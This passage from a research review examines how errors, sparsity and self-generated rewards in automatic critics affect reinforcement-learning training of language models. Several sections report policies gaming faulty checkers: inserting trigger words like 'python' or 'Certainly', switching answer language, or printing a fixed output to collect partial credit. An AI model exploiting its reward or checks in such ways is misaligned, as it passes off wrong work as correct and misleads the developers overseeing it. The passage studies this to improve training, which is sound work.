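|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 as labeller, simple and detailed prompts | 76.1%, 78.0% | Detailed prompt's policy wins 59% of direct comparisons |
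| Reward models trained on those labels, detailed and simple prompts | 74.2%, 77.9% | The same two policies, so the less accurate reward model wins 59% |
| Small and large PaLM 2 as labellers | 62.7%, 78.0% | Both beat the start 59% of the time at equal length |
| Reward models for harmlessness, from AI and human labels | 69.7%, 72.1% | 88% and 76% of answers harmless |
| GPT-4o and RLTHF, dialogue | 74.7%, 89.6% | 49.2% and 58.1% wins against the start |

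The top two rows describe the same pair of training runs. The run with more accurate labels produced the better policy, even though its reward model was the less accurate of the two. Lee and colleagues present the benefit of better labels as tentative, since the evidence comes from two policies, and the better policy's share falls to 55% at equal length.

RLTHF is the clearest positive case, where accuracy improved by about 15 points. Gupta and Joshi describe another, in which training reached a best reward of 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier but levelled off at 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. In the reversals, accuracy differed by less than 4 points. So a large improvement in a critic probably helps, but a small one is a weak predictor of better results.

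Lee and colleagues attribute part of the mismatch to the choice of test data. A reward model trained on human labels has an advantage on held-out labels from the same source, because it can learn the labellers' habits as well as their judgment of quality. This could explain why the reward model trained on AI labels produced the safer policy despite scoring lower on harmlessness. It cannot explain the mismatch for the two prompts, because both of those reward models were trained on AI labels.

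Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart a critic scores two answers, though this gap affects the policy learned through reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Lee and colleagues gave the reward a weight of 0.95 and the penalty a weight of 0.05, so the best policy multiplies the reference probability of an answer with reward $r$ by $e^{19r}$. Suppose two reward models both score A above C, one by 0.1 and the other by 0.5. They are equally accurate on this pair, but the first multiplies the ratio of A's probability to C's by about 7, and the second by about 13,000. A reward model whose score gaps are large when it ranks a pair correctly and small when it doesn't can therefore train a better policy than a slightly more accurate model with the opposite pattern.

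The fine-tuned mathematics verifier failed for a different reason. Its accuracy was measured on answers that other models had written, and training moved the policy towards answers that were rare or absent in that set. If the verifier wrongly accepts a pattern that no test answer contains, the error does not affect its measured accuracy, but the policy can learn to use that pattern in every answer. A developer can look for such patterns in advance by testing the verifier on answers designed to fool it, or on samples from a short training run. For reward models, Lee and colleagues believe the real test is to train a policy and have people judge its answers, which takes far more work than measuring accuracy on a fixed set.

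## Experiments that add errors to the feedback

Real critics differ in many ways, so comparing two of them rarely shows which errors harmed the trained policy. Researchers can instead start with a reliable critic, such as a set of unit tests, and add a known amount of error to its verdicts. They train the policy on the corrupted verdicts and evaluate it with the original critic.

The experiments below add errors to a verifier's rewards. For errors in preferences, Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Li and colleagues in which a method built to tolerate noise did much worse when the errors depended on features of the options. A method with no special protection against noise often did better.

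### Errors that hit a group or a single answer

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained two models with GRPO on 374 MBPP problems. The policy wrote 16 programs per problem, and each program's reward was the share of the problem's three tests that it passed. In every noisy condition in the table, each test result had a 10% chance of being flipped. The noisy conditions differ only in which results were flipped together.

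| What flips together | Qwen3 8B, final score | GLM4 9B, final score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean tests) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results for all 16 programs | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's results for all 16 programs | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All results for one program | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Nothing: each result flips on its own | 0.852 | 0.864 |

The scores are average rewards from the intact tests on 90 held-out problems. Before training, Qwen3 scored 0.487 and GLM4 scored 0.609. Most of the noisy conditions had only one or two runs, so small differences mean little, but both models did better when an error affected the whole group.

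Plesner and colleagues explain why whole-group errors do so little harm. A complete flip turns every reward *r* into 1 − *r*, which reverses every advantage in the group. If *A* is the clean advantage and *p* the chance of a flip, the average advantage is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

With *p* at 0.1, the average update keeps its direction and loses a fifth of its size.

Flipping the verdicts of individual programs can change their order within a group. When all 16 programs in a group are correct, the clean tests give GRPO no signal, and neither does flipping every verdict, since all 16 then fail together. But if each verdict flips independently with a 10% chance, at least one correct program will appear to fail in 81% of such groups. If exactly one does, its advantage is −3.87. All-correct groups become more common as the policy improves, which may be why single-program errors do more harm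 than whole-group errors.

The researchers then varied the rate of whole-group flips for Qwen3. Averaged over two late checkpoints, the score stayed within 1 point of the clean result (0.890) at rates up to 20% and was 2 points below it at 30%. The confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the evidence that low rates are harmless is weaker than these averages suggest. At higher rates, the best scores in each run were on average 8 points below those of the clean runs at 40% and 30 points below at 50%.

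Test results flipped at a rate of 50% carry no information, yet the best score still rose from 0.487 to 0.599, probably because the noise did not affect the 0.25 penalty for answers without a properly marked code block. Better formatting may also account for some of the improvement in the other runs.

Plesner and colleagues also tried unequal rates of false positives and false negatives, but their design cannot show which kind of error is worse. For each group of 16 programs, one random draw decided whether all passes became failures, and another decided whether all failures became passes. If only one change happened, all 16 programs got the same reward, so the group provided no training signal. If both happened, every advantage was reversed. Swapping the two error rates does not change the probability of each outcome. Gupta and Joshi cite the paper as advising that precision should come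 first, but Plesner and colleagues now say that their results do not support a general preference.

### Errors that hit whole questions

Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for a fixed share of questions and trained with PPO. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500 when rewards were flipped for 40% of questions, compared with 75.85% when no rewards were flipped. At 50%, the model learned nothing, as the theory predicts when *J* is zero.

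The starting score is suspiciously low, which may help explain a gain of 67 points from such a weak signal (*J* is 0.2). In tests by Cai and colleagues, the related model Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 52.0% on the same benchmark before any reinforcement learning. Many of the early answers in the Lv experiment may have been in a format that the checker could not parse, and a policy can probably learn a format from a weaker signal than it needs to learn mathematics.

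In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, but noise may not be the only cause. When Plesner and colleagues trained the same model on MBPP with clean tests, its score peaked at 0.658 and then fell to 0.505. If a model's training is already unstable, a little noise may be enough to make it fail.

The effect of errors also depends on the training set-up. In experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, independent flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Those runs used a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data, but did not clip the probability ratio. In a short test, restoring the clipping raised the score under noisy feedback by about 6 points.

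### Wrong labels from the model's own mistakes

A perfect answer checker still rewards wrong answers if its reference answer is wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied this case with labels taken from a model's own mistakes. They started with a dataset that Shao and colleagues had built from wrong answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In a random sample of 20 of these supposedly wrong labels, 8 were right.

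Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, compared the labels with those lists using software and a model judge, and checked samples by hand. They removed 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 problems with wrong labels, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems with GRPO.

When every label was wrong, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with clean labels, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on problems from AIME and AMC, two American mathematics competitions. The average drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. Training with a reward that only checked whether the answer was in a box worked as well as training with entirely wrong labels, or better, so the model apparently learned little from the wrong labels beyond the format.

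The model matched these labels easily because it already tended to write them, and its average training reward was about 2.5 times as high as with clean labels. The trained model solved more problems than the untrained model when each had one attempt per problem, but fewer, by up to 6.1 points, when each had several. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation-bias loop, in which training reinforces mistakes the model already tends to make and makes it less likely to try other answers.

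On these problems *J* is negative, because the checker rejects every right answer and accepts one wrong answer. The formula describes the training problems, where the policy did learn the wrong answers. It doesn't cover what carries over to new problems, which here seems to have been mostly the format.

Random labels did more damage. When Zhu and Kang replaced the reference answers with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, the trained model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained one. Hardly any of the model's answers would match such a label, so most groups would give no signal, and the rest would reward lucky guesses.

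Shao and colleagues reported that training on their wrong labels came within 5 points of clean training on MATH-500. Zhu and Kang attribute this mainly to correct labels hidden in the data. But based on their own figures, if the loss grows in a straight line between 10% and 100% wrong labels, correcting 16.4% of them is worth only about 1.5 points. The hidden correct labels probably explain only part of the difference between a loss of 5 points and one of 9.

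### Why both conclusions can hold

Gupta and Joshi explain the apparent contradiction between "An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough" and "Noisy Data is Destructive" by the type of error, and the training mechanics support their explanation. Plesner and colleagues redrew the flips each time a problem came up, so a correct program marked wrong in one pass could be rewarded in the next. A wrong label rewards the same wrong answer in every pass, so the policy can learn to give that answer.

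The error rates also mean different things. Flipping half of all groups means that the test results no longer favour right answers at all, whereas if half of the labels are wrong, the policy still gets correct feedback from the other half.

The measured losses differ less than the papers' titles suggest. Flipping the rewards for 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's MATH-500 score by 3.8 points in the Lv experiment, and wrong labels on half the problems lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by a little over 3. The models and training methods differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but neither loss is catastrophic. Whether such a loss is acceptable depends on the alternative. Training with an imperfect verifier is much better than not training at all, but a developer who could have corrected the labels gives up several points by not doing so.

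### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

In the experiments so far, the policy could not earn a reward by adding some irrelevant feature to its answers. Egashira and colleagues tested that case directly, using arithmetic tasks and a rule-based checker with planted faults. Gupta and Joshi report these conditions and outcomes:

| Error planted in the checker | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Random false positives or false negatives | Slower learning; the model OLMo also ended lower when the checker rejected half of its right answers |
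| Rejects right answers throughout one domain | Progress stops early |
| Rejects answers in English | The policy answers in Chinese |
| Accepts wrong answers that contain "python" | Accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a clean checker |
| Accepts wrong answers that open with "Certainly" | Accuracy levels off at 64.3% |
| Accepts wrong answers with a trigger, but only half the time | The policy does not exploit it |

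The size of the loss tracked how often the untrained policy produced the trigger, multiplied by how much extra reward the trigger brought. A fault in the checker is therefore harmless if the policy never produces the trigger or gains too little extra reward when it does.

The initial error rate can greatly understate the harm from this kind of fault. Suppose 1% of the policy's wrong answers contain the trigger word and the checker makes no other mistakes. *J* is 0.99, and random errors at that rate would hardly matter. But each answer with the trigger earns a full reward, so training makes the word more common and the false-positive rate rises. Once every answer contains the word, the checker accepts them all, so all the advantages are zero and the reward can no longer correct the policy.

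The same process occurs in the language condition with false negatives, where the checker rejects correct answers. A policy that can switch languages loses little accuracy, though its users may not want answers in Chinese. When the checker rejects a whole domain, the policy has no similar way to avoid the errors.

### Gains from random rewards

Shao and colleagues also gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B rewards unrelated to its answers, and its MATH-500 accuracy rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. Training on random labels is different because an answer still has to match the label to earn a reward. Gupta and Joshi report that models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse, and that the Qwen gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

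Researchers have proposed three explanations:

- **Clipping.** Random rewards push an answer up as often as down, so the average update should be zero. Clipping breaks the symmetry. With a margin of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach the upper limit of 1.08, so clipping restrains only its falls. A token at 0.01 meets a limit in both directions, at 0.012 and 0.008. Training therefore tends to strengthen what the model already does most, and Shao and colleagues argue that for Qwen2.5-Math this means reasoning in the style of computer code.
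- **Contamination.** Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
- **Model strength.** Chen and colleagues calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to teach anything. They also find gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family, and link them to how strong a model is to begin with.

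Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. Contamination best fits the lack of gains on AIME 2025. But it does not explain why a meaningless reward would make a model give memorised answers, so something like the clipping effect is still needed. The first two explanations may therefore both be partly right.

A higher score after training doesn't prove that the critic supplied useful information. Developers can run the same training with random rewards to see how much of the gain depends on the critic.

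### Correcting for known error rates

Cai and colleagues address errors that depend only on whether an answer is right. Their backward correction replaces the verifier's reward $\tilde r$ with an estimate of the true one:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \text{FP}}{J}$$

With a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2, *J* is 0.7. An accepted answer then gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. Right answers average exactly 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. As with the unbiased DPO loss, the correction adds variance when *J* is small.

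The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, FN. It multiplies the gradient of an accepted answer by FN and that of a rejected one by FN − 1, which are +0.2 and −0.8 here. A right answer is accepted 80% of the time, so its average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. A wrong answer is accepted 10% of the time, so its average weight is 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, or −*J*. Training therefore lowers the probability of wrong answers, and right answers gain the probability that wrong ones lose.

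Neither correction works with ordinary GRPO, because both only shift or stretch the two possible rewards, and GRPO's standardisation undoes this. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected rewards directly in the update, without standardising them within the group.

The forward correction is used without standardisation, which makes the results harder to interpret. When all eight answers to a prompt fail, each gets a weight of −0.8, while ordinary GRPO gives them zero weight. Some of the benefit could therefore come from removing standardisation and not from the correction. A run with uncorrected rewards and no standardisation would separate the two effects.

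Cai and colleagues also tested their corrections in a case that violated their assumption, by making the checker's errors depend on an answer's format. The checker accepted 20% of wrong answers, and it rejected 5% of right answers in safe formats and 45% in risky ones. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% on six mathematics benchmarks. Uncorrected training lowered this to 17.6%, while the backward correction raised it to 31.2% and the forward correction raised it to 31.9%.

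The gains were smaller with a real rule-based checker. A small model re-examined about a tenth of the answers that the rules had rejected, and Cai and colleagues used its verdicts to estimate the false-negative rate during training. These are the average scores on the same six benchmarks:

| Model | Rules only | Rules and appeals | Rules, appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
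| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The correction raised scores by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rules alone. Appeals alone lowered the scores of three of the four models, although they are meant to restore rewards to right answers. The small model that reviews appeals may have overturned some justified rejections.

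Zhu and Kang found that the forward correction did not consistently improve on plain GRPO when half the problems had wrong labels, even when they supplied the true error rates. Four other modified algorithms did no better, and all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean labels. Knowing the average error rate helps little here because the checker is always right on some problems and always wrong on others. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested these corrections against a false positive that the policy can exploit.

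### Relabelling

A more direct remedy for wrong labels is to correct them. Zhu and Kang tried this on a random sample of 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries. One of them or a colleague proposed each correction, and a second person checked it. They corrected 372 examples (62%).

Training on the corrected version gave scores 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than training on the original, across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters. The forward correction again did not close this gap, and on GPT-OSS-120B it did significantly worse than plain GRPO.

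These errors came from human annotators, so the result does not depend on artificial noise. Relabelling requires careful work by at least two people per example, which is practical for 600 examples but much less so for 60,000. It also does not change the checker, so a policy that has learned to produce a phrase the checker always accepts would be rewarded whatever the label.

### Occasional access to a trusted critic

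To counter planted faults that the policy could exploit, Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. In runs that would otherwise have plateaued, using the perfect checker for one step in ten was enough that learning was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required using it for one step in two, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

Using a trusted critic for some of the training steps is least practical when a developer needs it most. A developer who can afford the trusted critic for half of all steps has little reason to use the faulty one. Ten per cent of steps is more realistic for an expensive critic, such as a panel of experts, but the developer cannot know beforehand whether an undiscovered fault will cause a plateau or a collapse.

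### The review of 58 studies

*Checking the Checkers* brings together many of these results. Gupta and Joshi used keyword searches and the reference lists of four starting papers to look for studies published up to September 2026 that measure, analyse or mitigate errors in automatic rewards. For each of the 58 studies, they recorded the verifier, the kind of error, the training set-up, the effect on the policy, and any remedy and its cost.

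The review's main conclusion is that the structure of a verifier's errors affects training more than their frequency does. When errors are random, the policy usually still learns, but more slowly. Systematic errors that the policy can't exploit gradually reduce accuracy or have a limited effect, while false positives that the policy can trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. Elsewhere, the review gives a more exact version of this conclusion, in which the structure of the errors determines which type of outcome occurs, and their rate affects how much the errors harm training within that type.

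The rate of random errors can matter far more than their structure. In the Plesner experiments, changing which results flipped together at a 10% error rate moved Qwen3's final score by about 3 points, while raising the rate of whole-group flips to 50% lowered its best score by 30 points. Structure matters more than rate when the policy can exploit the errors, because a word that was rare at the start of training could ruin the policy.

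The evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, few policies exceed 32 billion parameters, and most tasks are mathematical. Several central results rest on a single run or on one combination of policy and judge. Gupta and Joshi warn that contamination threatens every result for Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 or AIME 2024, including some from Zhu and Kang and some from Cai and colleagues. Gupta and Joshi also found no training studies of verification errors on long agentic tasks.

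The distinction between random and systematic errors comes from Egashira and colleagues, whose paper was one of the four starting points for the search, so studies that divide errors differently may have been harder to find. The review compares only the direction of effects because the models, budgets and reference standards vary too much across studies to compare effect sizes.

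## Experiments with sparse feedback

Even an error-free critic can give the policy little to learn from. It may give one verdict on a program of several hundred lines, or the same verdict on every answer to a prompt. Many prompts have no critic at all because nobody knows the right answer or has written tests. Researchers have tried to address each of these problems with denser feedback. Some of it comes from new measurements, such as extra test runs, and some only from a model's judgment.

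### Partial credit

Rewarding the share of tests that a program passes provides more information without extra test runs, because the executor has run the tests anyway. When all eight programs in a group fail at least one test, all-or-nothing scoring gives GRPO no signal, but partial credit still provides one if some programs pass more tests than others.

A program that passes more tests is not always closer to being correct. Suppose a problem asks for "yes" or "no", and 60% of its tests expect "no". A program that ignores its input and prints "no" scores 0.6, while a sound algorithm with a misspelt variable name scores 0. The policy can learn this trick for a whole class of problems, so the error in the score is exploitable.

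GRPO's standardisation makes this worse. If seven programs pass five tests out of ten and an eighth passes six, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as the only correct program in a group where the other seven fail every test. Partial credit therefore has its strongest influence in groups without a correct program, where no better program can outscore a shortcut. Plesner and colleagues rewarded the share of tests passed in all their MBPP runs, so their results do not show whether partial credit helped.

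### Verdicts on single functions

Nechnech and colleagues, who test each function of a program separately, assign their labels in four steps:

1. A larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, rewrites a known correct solution as several functions. They keep the rewrite only if it still passes the dataset's tests. This happened for 89% of the problems from APPS but only 44% of those from TACO, another set of programming problems.
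2. The larger model proposes test inputs for each function. Running the correct function on these inputs gives the expected outputs.
3. The policy gets the program with the function bodies removed and fills them in, eight times per problem.
4. Each function that the policy wrote replaces its counterpart in the correct program and runs against its tests. All the other functions are correct, so a failure points to the new one.

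Training then applies the KTO loss twice, once to the whole program using the result of the dataset's tests, and once to the tokens of each function using that function's label. Programs with fewer than two labelled functions get only the whole-program loss.

On five easier benchmark scores the method made little difference. The table gives the share of problems solved on the two hardest benchmarks.

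| Model | Benchmark | Start | DPO | KTO | KTO with function labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | BigCodeBench Hard | 5.4% | 5.4% | 6.1% | 6.8% |
| | LiveCodeBench | 5.2% | 5.6% | 5.2% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | BigCodeBench Hard | 10.1% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 12.8% |
| | LiveCodeBench | 10.0% | 11.2% | 11.6% | 12.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | BigCodeBench Hard | 10.8% | 11.5% | 12.2% | 12.8% |
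| | LiveCodeBench | 12.7% | 12.7% | 12.7% | 13.1% |

The paper reports that the 3B model improves on KTO by 11.3% on BigCodeBench Hard, which amounts to solving two more of the 148 problems. But the gain is repeatable, since function labels beat plain KTO on both benchmarks in each of three training runs. The comparison with DPO is less fair, because DPO cannot use problems where the policy's solutions all passed or all failed.

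The labels identify faulty functions. Nechnech and colleagues took failing programs that had both functions labelled good and functions labelled bad, and replaced the bad ones with correct versions. This repaired 74.9% of the programs, compared with 32.9% when they replaced randomly chosen functions and 1.2% when they replaced functions labelled good.

It is less clear whether the policy improved because the feedback located the fault. When the loss ignored conflicts between function-level and whole-program verdicts, the 3B model's score on BigCodeBench Hard fell back to 11.5%, the same as plain KTO, and its LiveCodeBench score fell to 11.9%. Yet the loss still covered ordinary failing programs with one bad function, where the argument for function-level feedback is strongest. The benefit may therefore come mostly from the extra tests, which catch faults that the dataset's tests miss. An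 experiment could test this by using the extra tests to correct the whole-program verdicts, without any function-level loss.

A model judge was a poor substitute for running the tests. Nechnech and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 mini each function with its tests and asked whether it would pass. The judge recognised 94.1% of the failing functions but only 52.2% of the passing ones, so *J* was 0.46. It supplied as many verdicts as the executor, but the 3B model trained on them scored 9.5% on BigCodeBench Hard, below both plain KTO and the untrained model.

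### Steps that change the outcome

A single verdict on a whole attempt is a worse problem for agents, models that work through many steps with tools such as web search, because one wrong search can spoil an otherwise sensible attempt. In *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) look for the steps that decided the outcome and train only on those.

Critical Step Optimization (CSO) starts from attempts in which the policy failed. At each step, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a stronger model, proposes five alternative actions, then scores the original action and the alternatives from 0 to 1. A step becomes a candidate if the original scores below 0.45 and some alternative scores above 0.65. The policy then continues from each high-scoring alternative to the end of the task. If it reaches the right answer, the alternative and the original action form a preference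 pair for DPO.

The policy was an agent with 8 billion parameters. On 103 text-only questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, CSO raised its accuracy from 35.9% to 49.5%. DPO on every step, using the same model's scores, reached only 38.9%. An ablation separates the scores from the reruns:

| How the pairs were selected | Pairs | Accuracy on GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Model's scores, then reruns | 671 | 49.5% |
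| Reruns only | 1,967 | 48.5% |
| Model's scores only | 4,126 | 43.6% |

Most of the advantage over unverified scores comes from the reruns, which are new measurements. The scores mainly reduce the number of pairs needed. Leaving them out lost only about one question but required three times as many pairs.

Part of the improvement comes from the stronger model's actions rather than better feedback. When the policy supplied the successful alternatives itself, accuracy rose half as much, to 42.7%.

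The test for a critical step can also flag harmless steps, because the procedure does not rerun the original action. Suppose the policy would succeed in 20% of reruns from a given point whichever action it took. If each of the five alternatives gets one rerun, at least one would succeed 67% of the time, and the step would look critical even though the original action did no harm. Repeating the original action a few times would expose such cases, but it would require more reruns, and CSO already used 19% more tokens to build its data than DPO on every step.

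### Groups with identical verdicts

GRPO learns nothing from the pass/fail results when every response in a group passes or every one fails. At a 5% pass rate, this happens in about two-thirds of groups of eight. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO that Gupta and Joshi describe, removes these groups from the training batch. This keeps them from diluting the update but adds no information, and a developer who wants full batches has to sample more prompts to replace the removed groups.

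Larger groups add information because the same trusted critic judges more answers, but they take more programs per informative group. At a 5% pass rate, a developer needs about 24 programs for each informative group when groups have eight members, and about 66 when they have 64. The extra programs are worthwhile when the developer has few prompts and cannot skip the hard ones.

Filtering can also concentrate a critic's errors. When every program in a group is correct, filtering drops the group if the executor accepts them all, but keeps it if the executor wrongly rejects some of them, because the verdicts are then mixed.

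Another approach is to choose prompts of medium difficulty in advance, since a group of responses to a prompt with a pass rate near 50% rarely all get the same verdict. One group of eight is too small to measure difficulty well, because a prompt with a 5% pass rate usually produces no passes and so looks the same as an impossible one. The estimates also go out of date, since a prompt that is too hard at the start may become useful later. Developers who look for hard problems will also collect broken ones, like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

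When every answer fails verification, a second evaluator can still rank them. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Agrawal and colleagues that used a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps. When this model supplied the whole reward for a small policy, the policy exploited the scores, and its accuracy on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. Using the model only when every answer in the group had failed avoided this problem. The step scores can still be wrong, but used this way they can never rank a failed answer above one that the verifier accepted.

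### ExecuCritic's gate

*ExecuCritic* lets a learned critic influence every group, but only to the extent that it agrees with the executor. For each prompt, the policy writes eight programs and the executor returns 1 or 0 for each. The critic writes a short diagnosis of each program and estimates the probability that it passes. The method standardises the executor's results into the usual GRPO advantage $A_i$ and the critic's estimates into a second advantage $S_i$, then combines them:

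$$\tilde{A}_i = A_i + \alpha\,\rho\,S_i$$

Here α is 0.5, and ρ, which ranges from −1 to 1, is the rank correlation between the two sets of scores within the group.

Take programs A to D under the stronger tests, with all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose the critic gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. With Spearman's formula for rank correlation, ρ is 0.89:

| Program | Executor's advantage | Critic's advantage | Combined |
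|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.00 | +1.30 | +1.58 |
| B | +1.00 | +0.56 | +1.25 |
| C | −1.00 | −0.56 | −1.25 |
| D | −1.00 | −1.30 | −1.58 |

The critic breaks the ties, so the readable program A now gains more than B, and the crashing program D loses more than C. But the gate cannot check how the critic orders tied programs. If the critic's scores for A and B were swapped, ρ would still be 0.89 and B would gain more than A. The critic gets its influence from separating passes from failures, but that influence also affects the ranking of programs that the executor scores equally.

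The gate also does nothing for groups with identical verdicts, where the rank correlation ρ is undefined. If the code sets it to zero, the group gives the policy no signal, as in ordinary GRPO. When the executor's scores contain ties and the critic's do not, ρ cannot reach 1. With four passes out of eight, a critic that ranks every pass above every failure gets 0.87. With a single pass it gets only 0.58, so the critic has less influence on hard prompts, where extra feedback would help most.

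The critic trains on the same programs as the policy. Its loss rewards a correct prediction of the verdict, a gap of at least 0.2 between the scores of passing and failing programs, and a correct diagnosis of the type of failure, such as a timeout or a wrong import. The ablations used Qwen3-8B, and the scores are averages over six coding benchmarks:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method, groups of 8 | 48.3% |
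| Critic has no influence on the policy's training | 45.2% |
| Critic's influence not scaled by agreement | 46.0% |
| No required gap between passes and failures | 46.3% |
| No training on failure types | 46.7% |
| Only one round of attempts after training | 46.9% |
| Groups of 4 | 46.1% |
| Groups of 16 | 48.5% |

Without the gate, the critic improved the score by only 0.8 points, and the gate added another 2.3. Doubling the group size to 16 added 0.2 points but required twice as many test runs, so at this size using the learned critic was more worthwhile than drawing more samples.

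Ordinary GRPO with groups of 16 scored 44.9%, 3.4 points below this method. Part of that lead comes from how the method is used after training. The policy writes eight programs, the critic chooses three to run, and if all three fail, the critic's diagnosis goes into another attempt, for up to three rounds. Limiting the method to one round reduces the lead by 1.4 points.

The figures for the critic's reliability call for some caution. The rank correlation reached 0.71, and the critic scored a passing program above a failing one 72.8% of the time. If both figures described the same programs and no scores were tied, a rate of 72.8% would limit the correlation to at most about 0.4. The correlation may have been averaged within prompts, while the other figure was calculated across all programs together.

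### Rewards from the policy's own answers

Without an answer key or tests, developers can still reward the policy for agreeing with itself. In the majority-vote method, the policy answers a question many times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1. Self-certainty rewards confidence instead. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give its formula as the average divergence between a uniform distribution *U* over the vocabulary and the policy's prediction of the next token:

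$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \text{KL}\big(U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

The reward is zero if the policy assigns every token the same probability and grows as the policy becomes more certain. Neither reward depends on whether the answer is correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proposition that majority-vote training drives the probability of the initially most likely answer to 1, even if that answer is wrong. He et al. similarly conclude that training on any of the self-generated rewards they analyse sharpens the model's existing preferences.

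Majority-vote training can raise accuracy because if a policy is right 40% of the time and its mistakes are spread over many different answers, its most common answer is correct. Gupta and Joshi report that majority-vote training on the AIME 2024 test questions, without their answers, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on them from 12.9% to 40.2%, although contamination may have contributed to this gain.

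At the start of such training, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. When the majority answer is wrong, most of the other answers are usually wrong too, so their zero rewards are correct. This high reward accuracy can be misleading. Suppose a policy gives 16 answers, of which four agree on a wrong value, two are right, and ten are wrong in different ways. Ten of the 16 rewards are correct, but the four matching wrong answers are rewarded and the two right answers are not, so *J* is −0.29.

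The gains did not last on larger training sets. He et al. found that accuracy rose and then fell with every self-generated reward they tested. Gupta and Joshi report that even the most stable settings collapsed by about 1,000 steps. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in 260 steps while the average reward kept rising. The damage can go unnoticed for a while if only average accuracy is measured. In another study, the policies lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7% new ones, although their single-attempt accuracy stayed level or rose.

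*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) offers an explanation for why small sets of problems are safer. A change that affects all answers alike, such as a preference for one particular number, is rewarded on every problem, while a change that helps with one problem is rewarded only on that problem. Adding problems therefore strengthens the shared habit. The paper also describes an opposing effect, in which sharpening generalises across problems and extra data stops causing collapse. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) still treats the question of when training without labels works as unsettled.

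### Labels for a fifth of the problems

A small number of true labels can prevent the collapse, but it matters which problems get them. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, first confirmed the cause by removing every problem whose majority answer was wrong, which kept training stable. They then used true labels for 20% of the problems.

They measure a label's value by the distance between the GRPO advantages computed from the true answer and those computed from the majority answer. Suppose four of eight answers share a wrong value, two are right and two are wrong in other ways. Replacing the majority label with the true one reverses the direction of training for the right answers and the majority answers, and the distance is 5.0. If none of the eight is right, the true label sets all eight advantages to zero, and the distance is 2.8.

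Nobody can calculate this distance before buying the label, so small classifiers estimate it from the spread of answers, their lengths and the policy's internal activations. The method, called CARE, keeps the majority answer where it looks reliable, buys labels where the estimated distance is largest, and drops the remaining problems. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Start | Majority vote | 20% labels, random | 20% labels, CARE | All labels |
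|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.9% | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.7% | 32.0% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.4% | 36.5% | 35.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |

Labels for random problems did not help, but CARE closed 55% to 88% of the gap between majority voting and full labelling. The majority-vote scores seem high for runs that collapsed, probably because they come from each run's best checkpoint.

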